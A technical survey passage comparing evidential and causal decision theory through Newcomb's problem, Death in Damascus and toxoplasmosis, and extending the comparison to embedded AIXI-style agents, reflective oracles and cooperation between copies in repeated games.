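Evidence from the action about which model K is true now has no influence. But Schwarz points out that this formula makes the interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the two models can be "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Taking both boxes is then a dollar better in each, even if we condition on the ordinary choice. This is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed around 1980. An evidentialist rejects it as a rule for choosing, so the disagreement about rationality that Glymour and Meek hoped to remove returns.

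#### Stern's defence

Stern accepts the objection about uncertain models but keeps conditional expected utility, and adds a condition on genuine choices instead. Suppose every causal model that the agent considers possible gives an intervention X the same chance c. In each model $P_i$, X is independent of some outcome Y that it does not affect. If the agent's confidence in the models is $\alpha_i$, then

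$$P(X\mid Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,c\,P_i(Y)}{\sum_i\alpha_i\,P_i(Y)}=c=P(X),$$

so X and Y are independent in the agent's beliefs too. In the smoking program, this amounts to replacing the second line with `will = flip(0.5)`. The act of choosing then gives no information about `rate`, and the probability of `well` stays at 0.5.

Two conditions would guarantee this result. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option. Under Chance Indifference, every option must have the same chance, so that the agent is not inclined toward any of them.

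The conditions differ when the agent knows something about the effects of its choice. In one of Stern's cases, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic disorder that is far more dangerous. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that either cause always produces low weight and that the disorder has a prior probability of 10%. Given low weight, the probability of the disorder is 10% if she intervenes to smoke and 100% if she intervenes not to. Maximising conditional expected utility then leads her to take up smoking, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes. She has conditioned on a common effect, as program (b) does with its OBSERVE line.

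Chance Transparency doesn't help her, because she may know all the chances exactly, but Chance Indifference does. The oracle's news makes it more likely that she will smoke, so the chances are no longer equal and she has no genuine choice on that evidence. Stern had earlier proposed that she instead reason as if some outside intervention had made the baby underweight, in which case smoking is no longer attractive.

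This defence requires a demanding idea of choice. It implies that the agent in program (a), whose disposition settles its action, never makes a genuine choice, and neither does anyone whom upbringing or habit inclines towards one option. Stern doesn't insist that Chance Indifference is true, and suggests that if it is false, an interventionist has a new argument against the causal recommendations. The defence also offers no recommendation for Schwarz's robot, which is a drawback in a theory that people might want to program into robots.

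### Doing nothing

Defenders of EDT can also reach causal advice by conditioning on whatever the action and the outcome have in common, as in the tickle defence. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this does not reproduce all causal reasoning. For example, if a computer usually works and its owner knows nothing about repairs, the owner should leave it alone, because doing so changes nothing and meddling would make things worse.

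Vassend's formal example is a system with the structure of this program, to which the numbers and labels are additions:

```
pressure = uniform(low, high)
valve    = pressure if flip(0.9) else other(pressure)
works    = (valve == pressure)
```

The machine works 90% of the time if left alone. Overwriting the valve line with either setting lowers this to 50%, because the valve no longer follows the pressure. For a causal agent, doing nothing means running the program unedited, so both parts of the owner's reasoning hold.

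An evidential agent can condition on the pressure but not on doing nothing, because doing nothing isn't a setting of the valve and so has no line in the program to observe. The agent has to add its own action to the program, with the values "leave alone", "force low" and "force high". If all three are equally likely, the machine works with probability (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 63%, and leaving it alone raises that to 90%. Vassend presents a proof that this increase is unavoidable. The overall probability is an average over the agent's possible actions, so it cannot equal the probability under the best action if all the others are worse. The proof also assumes that the agent gives some chance to meddling. An agent certain to leave the machine alone can accept both parts of the reasoning, but the models of Everitt and colleagues exclude that certainty.

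The evidential agent in the example still chooses correctly, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend objects that the agent cannot reach this choice in the natural way, by simply setting its overall probability to the machine's past record, and that its forecast for the machine depends on its forecast of its own choice. An evidentialist can fairly answer that people compiled the record while leaving the machine alone, so it is the right figure for the probability *given* leaving it alone.

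Vassend's reply to the enlarged program is harder to answer. The 50% figures came from editing the original program, and the evidential agent then used them as its conditional probabilities. If that is allowed, the agent can also set the probability of cancer given smoking to its value under an intervention in the smoking case. EDT would then agree with CDT everywhere, so Vassend concludes that evidentialists must explain which conditional probabilities an agent may adopt without reasoning about causes.

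## Agents that learn a joint model of the world and themselves

In the examples so far, a modeller chose the probabilities that link an agent's actions to the rest of the world. An agent could instead start with a broad prior and learn these probabilities. AIXI, the standard theory of such a learner, treats the agent as separate from the world it learns about. In newer versions, the agent also predicts its own behaviour, so its actions become evidence about the world, as they are under EDT.

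### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general artificial intelligence. Its hypotheses are environments, programs that take in actions and output percepts. An environment whose shortest description has K bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every percept and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, partly because some of the programs never finish and no general method can identify all of them.

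In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare an agent like AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, sees it only through the screen, and does not appear in it. They call such agents "dualistic".

AIXI treats its actions as interventions, because an action is an input to its environments and choosing it doesn't change their weights. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world with a second AIXI in it, because they are all programs and no program can do exactly what AIXI does.

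### Hypotheses that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes. A universe λ generates the whole history, so it gives a probability λ(a | h) to the agent's next action as well as a probability λ(e | ha) to the percept that follows. The agent's model ρ is a weighted mixture of universes, and it changes the weights twice in each step:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}.$$

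AIXI makes only the second update. With the first, the agent learns from its own action which universe it is probably in.

The small Newcomb's problem needs four universes, one for each combination of prediction and choice, with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. When the agent considers taking one box, it drops the two universes in which it takes both. It then rescales the remaining weights to 0.8 and 0.2, which again gives $8. As Meulemans and colleagues put it, the agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

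To choose a policy π, the agent replaces its predictions of its own actions with π and keeps its predictions of percepts:

$$\rho^\pi(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,\rho(e_i\mid h_ia_i).$$

An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under $\rho^\pi$ after every history. It is the action-evidential theory applied to a learned model.

The evidence matters only if the agent's prior links its policy to its environment. Suppose the prior weight of each universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the embedded best response is then the same as the policy of an ordinary Bayesian agent outside its environment.

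#### Why not another theory?

A causal version of this agent would update on percepts but not on its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. They also argue that an intervention is the right model of an action only if the agent is outside the system. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe's ordinary evolution, so they consider it artificial to represent its choice as a change imposed from outside.

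A causal decision theorist would not accept the first reason, since the disputed question is whether cooperating with a similar agent is rational. The second reason is about engineering convenience. The third is stronger, but the theorist can reply that overwriting an action is a way to compare options and does not require anything outside the universe to intervene in it.

Meulemans and colleagues set aside FDT, as they do the policy-evidential theory, because it is hard to formalize in their setting and has little connection to current prediction models. Their agent is uncertain which program it is, so it does not have to suppose that a fixed algorithm returned something else. When it considers an action, it needs only Bayes' rule to shift weight towards universes in which its program takes that action.

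#### Planning with a self-model

Unlike the embedded best response, Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its predictions of its own actions when it plans. It looks one step ahead and assumes that afterwards it will act as its self-model predicts. As the agent learns that it always makes this one-step improvement, its predictions come to include future improvements, so looking one step ahead has the effect of looking two steps ahead, then three.

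Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it does not treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues define a version that does, because it uses a single mixture over universes. They prove that neither version is guaranteed to become a perfect planner if it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, even when the true universe is among its hypotheses. This refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that an assumption behind their convergence result holds for all but some exotic sets of hypotheses. Agents that look further ahead over time do approach behavior that is optimal under their own beliefs.

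### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can come to cooperate with a copy of itself without seeing the copy's code. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and see each other's moves. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build goodwill.

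The agents are identical but do not know it. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs a copy of its policy, and the remaining 1 − α to the hypothesis that the two policies are independent draws from the same weighted list.

Let $m_k$ be the total weight of the policies on the list that would defect k times in a row against a defector. A history of k mutual defections has probability $m_k$ if the agents are copies, because only one policy has to fit it. It has probability $m_k^2$ if they are independent. The probability that the other agent is a copy is therefore

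$$c=\frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k+(1-\alpha)m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

The other player is a copy of the agent with probability c and an independent player otherwise. A copy makes the same move as the agent, while an independent player cooperates with some probability p whatever the agent does. The expected payoff is 2(c + (1 − c)p) for cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − c)p for defecting, so cooperating is better exactly when c is above one half.

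To add some numbers, let α be 0.25. Suppose that policies with a fifth of the total weight never stop defecting against a defector, and that half of the remaining weight switches to cooperation in each round. The values are then

| Round | Probability of a copy | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 53% | 1.21 | 1.16 |

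Both agents defect three times and cooperate in round 4. Each agent's probability that its opponent is a copy then jumps to 87%, because few policies on the list would have switched at exactly that point. Both agents cooperate in every later round. Against a different opponent, one round in which their actions differed would rule out a copy, and the agent would defect from then on.

If α were 0.1, the probability of a copy would never rise above 36%, and both agents would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents eventually cooperate if α exceeds $m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the weight of the policies that never stop defecting. Here the threshold is 1/6. A causal agent with the same beliefs would defect in every round for any α.

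### Equilibria when actions are evidence

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the other players' policies stay the same. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Agents that treat their moves as evidence need a different standard of stability, and Meulemans and colleagues define two such standards.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays an embedded best response to its own model, and that model gives the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the approximate version, the model's probability for any event may be wrong by up to ε.

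Their main theorem about repeated games has four assumptions:

- The game goes on forever, and every agent sees all moves and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's model gives every history and action positive probability.
- The true universe, with the agents in it, has positive weight in each agent's model.
- Each agent plays an embedded best response.

By the theorem, for any ε above zero, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. The priors determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the example above, it is mutual cooperation if α is 0.25 and mutual defection if α is 0.1.

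Once the agents in the example have settled on cooperation, their models assign defection a probability close to zero. In the limit this probability is zero, so conditioning on defection is undefined. The definition therefore uses the limit of a sequence of models in which every action has positive probability. Suppose these models assign probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection. However small δ becomes, both agents always choose the same action, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

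An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter, because all the agents must fill such gaps from the same dependency distribution. This is a prior over the universes that the situation allows, and it might reflect a common designer or shared genes. The agents use it only for actions that never occur in actual play. Suppose it implies that the agents' moves match with probability r. If both agents always cooperate, an agent that considers defecting expects r · 1 + (1 − r) · 3 = 3 − 2r, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if r is at least one half. If both always defect, an agent that considers cooperating expects 2r, so mutual defection is an equilibrium if r is at most one half. If r is above one half, an agent can justify cooperating but not defecting.

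The dependency distribution therefore determines the answer to the question on which EDT and CDT disagree. It has to come from outside the game, since records of play never include the action at issue.

Agents that all start with the same mixture eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their mixtures differ, they may settle into a subjective equilibrium whose behaviour doesn't match that of any embedded equilibrium.

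#### Games with hidden moves or unknown rewards

The results are weaker if agents see only part of what happens or have to learn their rewards. The agents then have correlated private histories, and Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for such histories. But in this setting, *any* combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and if it never changes its behaviour, it never sees evidence against this belief.

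The difference between evidential and causal reasoning also shrinks. Meulemans and colleagues rerun the prisoner's dilemma with ordinary Bayesian agents, but give weight α to an environment that copies the agent's move. These agents learn to cooperate above the same threshold. They believe that their cooperation *causes* the other agent's, which is false in this game. Everitt and colleagues' transformation, which moved uncertainty out of the hidden state, had the same effect on a causal agent in Newcomb's problem.

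### How simplicity makes similar agents informative

The result of the repeated game depended on α, the prior probability of a copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high α. A universe with two copies of an agent is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, because it needs only one agent description and an instruction to use it twice. In practice, they say, agents may be similar because they share an origin, as AI systems built on the same base model do, or because they find the same solution to the same problem.

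They measure how strongly a prior links a policy π to an environment ν (which may contain other agents) by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

This is zero if the prior treats the two as independent. In the repeated game, if a policy has a weight of 1/1000 on the list and α is 0.25, the prior makes a pair of copies of that policy about 250 times as probable as it would be under independence, so S is about 8 bits. A given pair of different policies is 0.75 times as probable as under independence, so S is slightly negative.

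If hypotheses get their weights from their description lengths, S is roughly the policy's description length plus the environment's, minus the length needed to describe both together, up to a constant. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the environment, which contains a copy of the policy, takes 1,100. If 1,110 bits are enough to describe both, they share about 990 bits.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that policies and environments are never independent under a prior of this kind, whatever programming language defines the description lengths. S can be arbitrarily large for some pairs. On average over universes drawn from the prior, an agent that uses this dependence predicts at least as well as one that has the same beliefs about policies and about environments but treats the two as independent.

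The theorem does not show that α is large enough for cooperation. Suppose there are about a thousand policies and each takes ten bits to describe. If the copying instruction adds no bits, a universe with two copies of one policy gets about a thousand times the weight of a universe with two particular different policies. But there are also about a thousand times as many universes with two different policies, so both classes have similar total weight. A copying instruction of three bits would reduce α to about 1/9, which is below the example's threshold of 1/6.

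Simplicity has a larger effect once the agents have done something complicated. If two players make the same series of unusual moves, the probability that one is a copy of the other rises quickly, because independent policies could match only through a long series of coincidences. Constant defection is so simple that two players who both do it provide little evidence of copying.

### Keeping the true universe among the hypotheses

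The convergence theorem requires the true universe to have positive weight in the agent's model. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*. In its general form, there must be a constant C above zero such that

$$\rho(h)\ge C\cdot\upsilon(h)$$

for every history h, where υ is the true universe. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing. If the true universe starts with weight 1/1024, the expected prediction error over the agent's whole life, measured as relative entropy, is at most $\log_2 1024=10$ bits.

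A grain of truth also protects the agent from the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues found in imitators. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, one of them describes the process that produces the agent's actions. The agent can then learn from its own actions without reaching false conclusions in the long run.

The condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow. Agent 1's best response to its beliefs may not be on agent 2's list. If we add it, agent 2's beliefs change, and its new best response may not be on agent 1's list. Adding that policy can change agent 1's best response, and so on. A solution needs a pair of lists for which each agent's best response to its beliefs is already on the other agent's list.

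In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this condition was easy to meet because the list of hypotheses only had to include "defect three times, then cooperate". Agents that consider every program don't meet it, because no program can compute the best response to a mixture of all programs. A universe that contains such an agent is therefore not among the agent's hypotheses.

#### Reflective oracles

One way to solve this problem is to give the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. With an ordinary oracle, the same problem would recur, because programs that use the oracle can raise new questions that it does not cover. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective* oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A question has the form "does this program, given this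 input, output 1 with probability greater than p?"

This invites a paradox, because a program can ask about itself and then do the opposite:

```
contrary():
    answer = ORACLE(contrary outputs 1 with probability > 1/2)
    return 0 if answer == 1 else 1
```

The program returns the opposite of the oracle's answer, so the oracle is wrong if it always answers 1 (for yes) or always answers 0. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability that the program returns 1 is exactly p, which is one half here. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program also returns 1 half the time, so the oracle is allowed to randomize.

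The same method resolves the case in which Bob wants to meet Alice at one of two bars and she wants to avoid him. Deeper reasoning kept changing their choices. With a reflective oracle, Bob can ask whether Alice goes to the first bar with probability above one half, and go to the bar she is more likely to choose. Alice asks the same about Bob and goes to the bar he is less likely to choose. If either of them favoured one bar, the other's response would give that person a reason to switch. The only consistent solution is for both to choose each bar half the time, and neither has to simulate the other.

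As Meulemans and colleagues recount, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, and later work used them to build versions of AIXI that can include one another in their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to hypotheses about universes. A program with access to the oracle can compute a mixture of all such universes, and another can compute an embedded best response to that mixture. When these agents are in an environment that also runs on such programs, the resulting universe is among their hypotheses, so the grain-of-truth condition holds.

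They also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose oracle answers questions directly about the agents' shared mixture. If a program never finishes, a reflective oracle may assign its missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, while the inductor leaves that probability out. But all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and they can consult it only a limited number of times for each action. This limit prevents them from planning over an unlimited future, so they approximate it by looking further ahead as time passes.

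#### What remains uncomputable

No program can do exactly what a reflective oracle does. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that converges on each answer, but nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. A program can therefore approximate an agent that uses one of these oracles, and the approximation keeps improving as the program runs. No one has shown this for AIXI without allowing it a small error.

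Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that any practical version, such as one built on a neural network, would probably lose the grain of truth, and they do not know how much of the theory would still hold. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Its answers about what each agent will do are already mutually consistent, so it solves part of the coordination problem before the agents interact.

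### What happens without an oracle

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to give it a simplicity prior over joint sequences of actions and percepts and let it plan as before. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent joint AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they examine whether it fails, as researchers had usually assumed it would.

Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its past actions, so it follows a form of action-evidential theory. However, its own choices are not computable and it has no oracle, so it has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

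Their test environment is about as simple as possible. Each action is 0 or 1, and the percept repeats it:

```
percept = action
```

They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint model never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts, given the actions, shrinks to zero. AIXI's usual mixture gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, so its probability for the same percepts never falls below that weight.

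Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols in a joint sequence can sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent in this case learns to predict the copied percept if it rescales these probabilities at every step to sum to one. Without rescaling, the model therefore keeps giving too much probability to the sequence ending, rather than to a wrong percept.

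With this rescaling, the joint model learns any deterministic environment that a program can produce, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with random steps, but the question is open. They have shown that without the rescaling, some action sequences make the joint model fail to learn something easy, but it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose those sequences.

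Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that falls between the evidential and causal approaches. It keeps only the part of each joint hypothesis that predicts percepts given actions, and updates the weights on percepts alone. Actions no longer shift weight between hypotheses, but an action can still count as evidence within a hypothesis, because a single hypothesis may be a mixture. They prove that this version's probabilities are never lower than AIXI's by more than a constant factor, so it avoids the failure in the copying environment.

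They regard the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles as an excellent approach that "neatly resolves the problems in this paper". Such an agent has its own policy among its hypotheses, so there is no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They think the approach's serious limitation is that the agent has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the theory would describe an agent that improves itself.

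### Obstacles that remain

*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which an embedded agent differs from AIXI. The embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

The framework of Meulemans and colleagues makes the most progress on the last of these, because the agent and the rest of the universe are both programs with the same oracle. Its agent can also predict itself, but it is an open question how the agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals. The agent's input and output channels are still well defined, because every history alternates between actions and percepts and the agent knows which are which. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model that goes further and treats the agent as some of the bits in the universe's computation.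 Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

The agent's limited size is the hardest problem to solve. A real agent cannot store even one complete description of a world larger than itself, so the true universe is not among its hypotheses. The agent therefore loses the guarantee that all the convergence results depend on.

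#### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant describe another obstacle, which arises when an agent can prove facts about its own code. In their example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five.

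If there is a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing", the agent will find it and take the five. That makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is then also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement, so the proof exists and the agent takes the five.

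An agent that uses probabilities and keeps every action possible does not fall for this proof, but it can make the same mistake in another way. Suppose its model contains three universes:

| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| Takes the five and gets $5 | 98% |
| Takes the ten and gets nothing | 1.5% |
| Takes the ten and gets $10 | 0.5% |

The agent expects 0.75 · $0 + 0.25 · $10 = $2.50 conditional on taking the ten, so it takes the five. This confirms the first universe. That universe is the true one, so the agent's prior has a grain of truth. If the choice repeats and the other two universes keep the same proportions after every history, the agent will predict its life almost perfectly and forgo $5 each time.

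Meulemans and colleagues warn that embedded agents may be especially prone to such traps. Like an ordinary agent, an embedded agent can have a false belief about what an action would do, but it can also treat its own departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Occasional random exploration could correct such beliefs, but it could also do lasting damage, and they leave open the problem of how to explore safely.

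## Choosing test problems that tell the methods apart

No decision theory recommends taking the five dollars, so an agent that takes them has made a mistake. To find out which theory an agent follows, or whether a programmer has coded a theory correctly, we need problems on which the theories give different answers.

### When conditioning and intervention must agree

Let $U(s,a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ if the hidden state is $s$. Subtracting the causal value of an action from its evidential value gives

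$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a)-V_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_s\bigl[P(s\mid a)-P(s)\bigr]\,U(s,a).$$

The difference is zero if only one hidden state is possible, if the action is equally likely in every state, or if the action is evidence only about things that don't affect the payoff. If the parasite were harmless, for example, petting the kitten would still be evidence of infection, but both theories would recommend petting.

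Most ordinary decisions meet one of these conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Savage considered only problems in which the options don't affect the probabilities of the states, and EDT and CDT give the same advice in all of them. An agent that handles such problems well could be following either theory. (A policy-evidential agent is an exception, as the picnic example showed.)

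### How strong the evidence has to be

Two theories can assign different values to the actions and still recommend the same one. In both Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem, there is a good state (a full box or good health) that is worth V more than the bad one. One of the actions also brings a small bonus k in either state. CDT always takes the bonus. EDT values taking it at k + V · P(good | take) and forgoing it at V · P(good | forgo), so it forgoes the bonus if

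$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{forgo})-P(\text{good}\mid\text{take})>\frac{k}{V}.$$

If a predictor has accuracy r for both choices, the two probabilities are r and 1 − r. The condition becomes 2r − 1 > k/V, or

$$r>\frac{1+k/V}{2}.$$

This gives the earlier threshold of 0.55 for prizes of $10 and $1, and 0.5005 for a million and a thousand dollars. The predictor need not be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. With the $10 and $1 prizes, a predictor that is right about 60% of one-boxers and 52% of two-boxers is accurate enough. The closed box is then full for 60% of one-boxers and 48% of two-boxers, a gap of 12 points where 10 are required.

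In the toxoplasmosis problem, suppose infected people pet the kitten with probability c and healthy people with probability 1 − c. If half of all people are infected, EDT values petting at 1 − 10c and not petting at −10(1 − c). Both equal −4.5 when c is 0.55, and EDT advises against petting when c is higher. The correlation coefficient between infection and petting is only 0.1 at c = 0.55, so EDT can advise against petting even when the link is very weak.

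The toxoplasmosis threshold also depends on how common the parasite is. With the original figures of 0.8 and 0.2, EDT would recommend petting if fewer than about 3% of people were infected, because petting would then raise the probability of infection by less than ten percentage points. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this complication because it specifies the probability of each prediction given the action, whereas the toxoplasmosis problem specifies the probability of the action given the state.

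Nozick thought that people would disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal expects that many people would take one box even at that accuracy. But he sees an advantage in high accuracy because it makes it harder for agents to think of themselves as exceptions. Someone facing a 90% accurate predictor might believe they are in the unusual 10%, but would find it harder to believe they are in an unusual 0.01%.

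A programmer checking code should also test predictor accuracies close to the threshold. For example, the faulty agent that weighted whole runs by exp(payoff) would pass a test with an 80% accurate predictor but fail one with a 60% accurate predictor.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the action prior can change the causal values but not the causal advice. In Death in Damascus it changes the advice too. Suppose Death waits in the right city 90% of the time and the traveller's model gives a probability of 0.7 to going to Aleppo:

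```
plan     = aleppo if flip(0.7) else damascus
death    = plan if flip(0.9) else other(plan)
city     = plan
survives = (city != death)
```

Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66. Overwriting the `city` line leaves this unchanged, so the traveller survives with probability 0.34 in Aleppo and 0.66 in Damascus. CDT therefore recommends Damascus. If the prior on Aleppo is q, the two probabilities are 0.9 − 0.8q and 0.1 + 0.8q, and the advice reverses when q falls below one half:

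| Prior on Aleppo | Survival in Aleppo, by intervention | Survival in Damascus, by intervention | Survival in either city, by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

A traveller who accepts the advice to stay in Damascus no longer has a prior of 0.7 on choosing Aleppo. Once they are nearly certain to stay, the causal probability of survival is about 0.9 in Aleppo and 0.1 in Damascus, so CDT recommends leaving. If they decide to leave, the advice reverses again. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects that a causal agent reasons as though Death could predict everything about it except its final decision. Nine out of ten travellers die whichever city they choose, so people who take CDT's advice survive at a rate of 0.1, not the 0.66 in the table.

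EDT is indifferent between the cities unless one costs more to reach. In Di Lavore and Román's model, a merchant must pay for the journey to Aleppo. Death predicts the merchant's choice perfectly, so the merchant will die either way, and the best choice under conditioning is to stay and save the fare.

### How causal theorists handle the instability

Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should make *ratifiable* choices, ones that still look best when the agent supposes it has made them. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because an agent that supposes it will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but still expects to be a dollar better off taking both. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because supposing that one will go to either makes the other look safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traveller has a ratifiable option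 if they can toss a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee.

Another approach is to let the probabilities change during deliberation. In a model by Brian Skyrms, the agent moves its action probabilities towards whichever option looks better, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose each step changes the probability of going to Aleppo by half the difference between the two chances of survival. Starting from 0.7, it falls to 0.54, 0.508 and 0.502, and settles at one half, so the original prior no longer determines the result.

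If the journey has a cost, the probabilities settle elsewhere. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the value of survival at 10 and the cost of fleeing at 1. Staying is then worth 10d and fleeing 9 − 10d, where d is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and these are equal at d = 0.45. With a 99% accurate Death, this corresponds to a probability of about 0.449 of fleeing. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't match these payoffs.)

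It is unclear what an agent should do when its deliberation ends this way. In Skyrms's model, an agent whose only options are the two cities remains undecided. James Joyce allows the agent to use a chance device with the right probabilities, if one is available. But once the device has picked a city, the agent has reason to wish it had picked the other. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the choice, but Joyce disagrees. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end in choosing an option.

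J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing the option that comes closest to being ratifiable. With Khan's payoffs and a 90% accurate Death, a traveller who supposes they will stay values staying at 1 and fleeing at 8, so staying falls short by 7. If they suppose they will flee, they value fleeing at 0 and staying at 9, so fleeing falls short by 9. Staying has the smaller shortfall, so the proposal recommends staying, as does EDT. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than all the others.

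Death in Damascus also tests attempts to reconcile the two theories. Simon Huttegger developed a version of the tickle defence in which an evidential agent learns about its own beliefs and desires by deliberating, until its action gives it no further evidence about the world. Khan finds that this always leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but that in Death in Damascus the result depends on exactly how the agent's beliefs change during deliberation. The results differ because of the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, once the agent's action is no longer evidence, the agent gives the box the same probability of being full whatever it does, and taking both boxes is better whatever that probability is. In Death in Damascus, staying is better if the agent's final probability that Death is in Aleppo is above 0.45, and fleeing is better if it is below.

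### Which problems separate the four methods

The table below compares conditioning on the next action, intervening on it, replacing the agent's program, and conditioning on the whole future policy, which is what the policy-evidential theory does. In the problems as used here, the predictor, the twin and Death all run the agent's program, because otherwise replacing the program would not affect them.

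| Problem | Condition on action | Intervene on action | Replace program | Condition on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Pet | Pet | Don't pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | See doctor; wouldn't pet | See doctor; would pet | See doctor; would pet | Skip doctor; don't pet |
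| Death in Damascus, with a fare | Stay | Depends on the prior | Stay | Stay |

Two problems are enough to separate all four methods if the tester can see each agent's whole plan. In sequential toxoplasmosis, only two of the methods, intervening on the action and replacing the program, lead to the same plan. Newcomb's problem separates those two.

A tester who sees only what the agents do needs a third problem, one-shot toxoplasmosis, to separate conditioning on the action from replacing the program. Agents using either method take one box and see the doctor in the first two problems. An agent that sees the doctor never meets a kitten, so the tester can't observe whether it would have petted one. No smaller set of problems from the table is enough, because only sequential toxoplasmosis distinguishes the two kinds of conditioning, and no other single problem separates the remaining three methods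 from one another.

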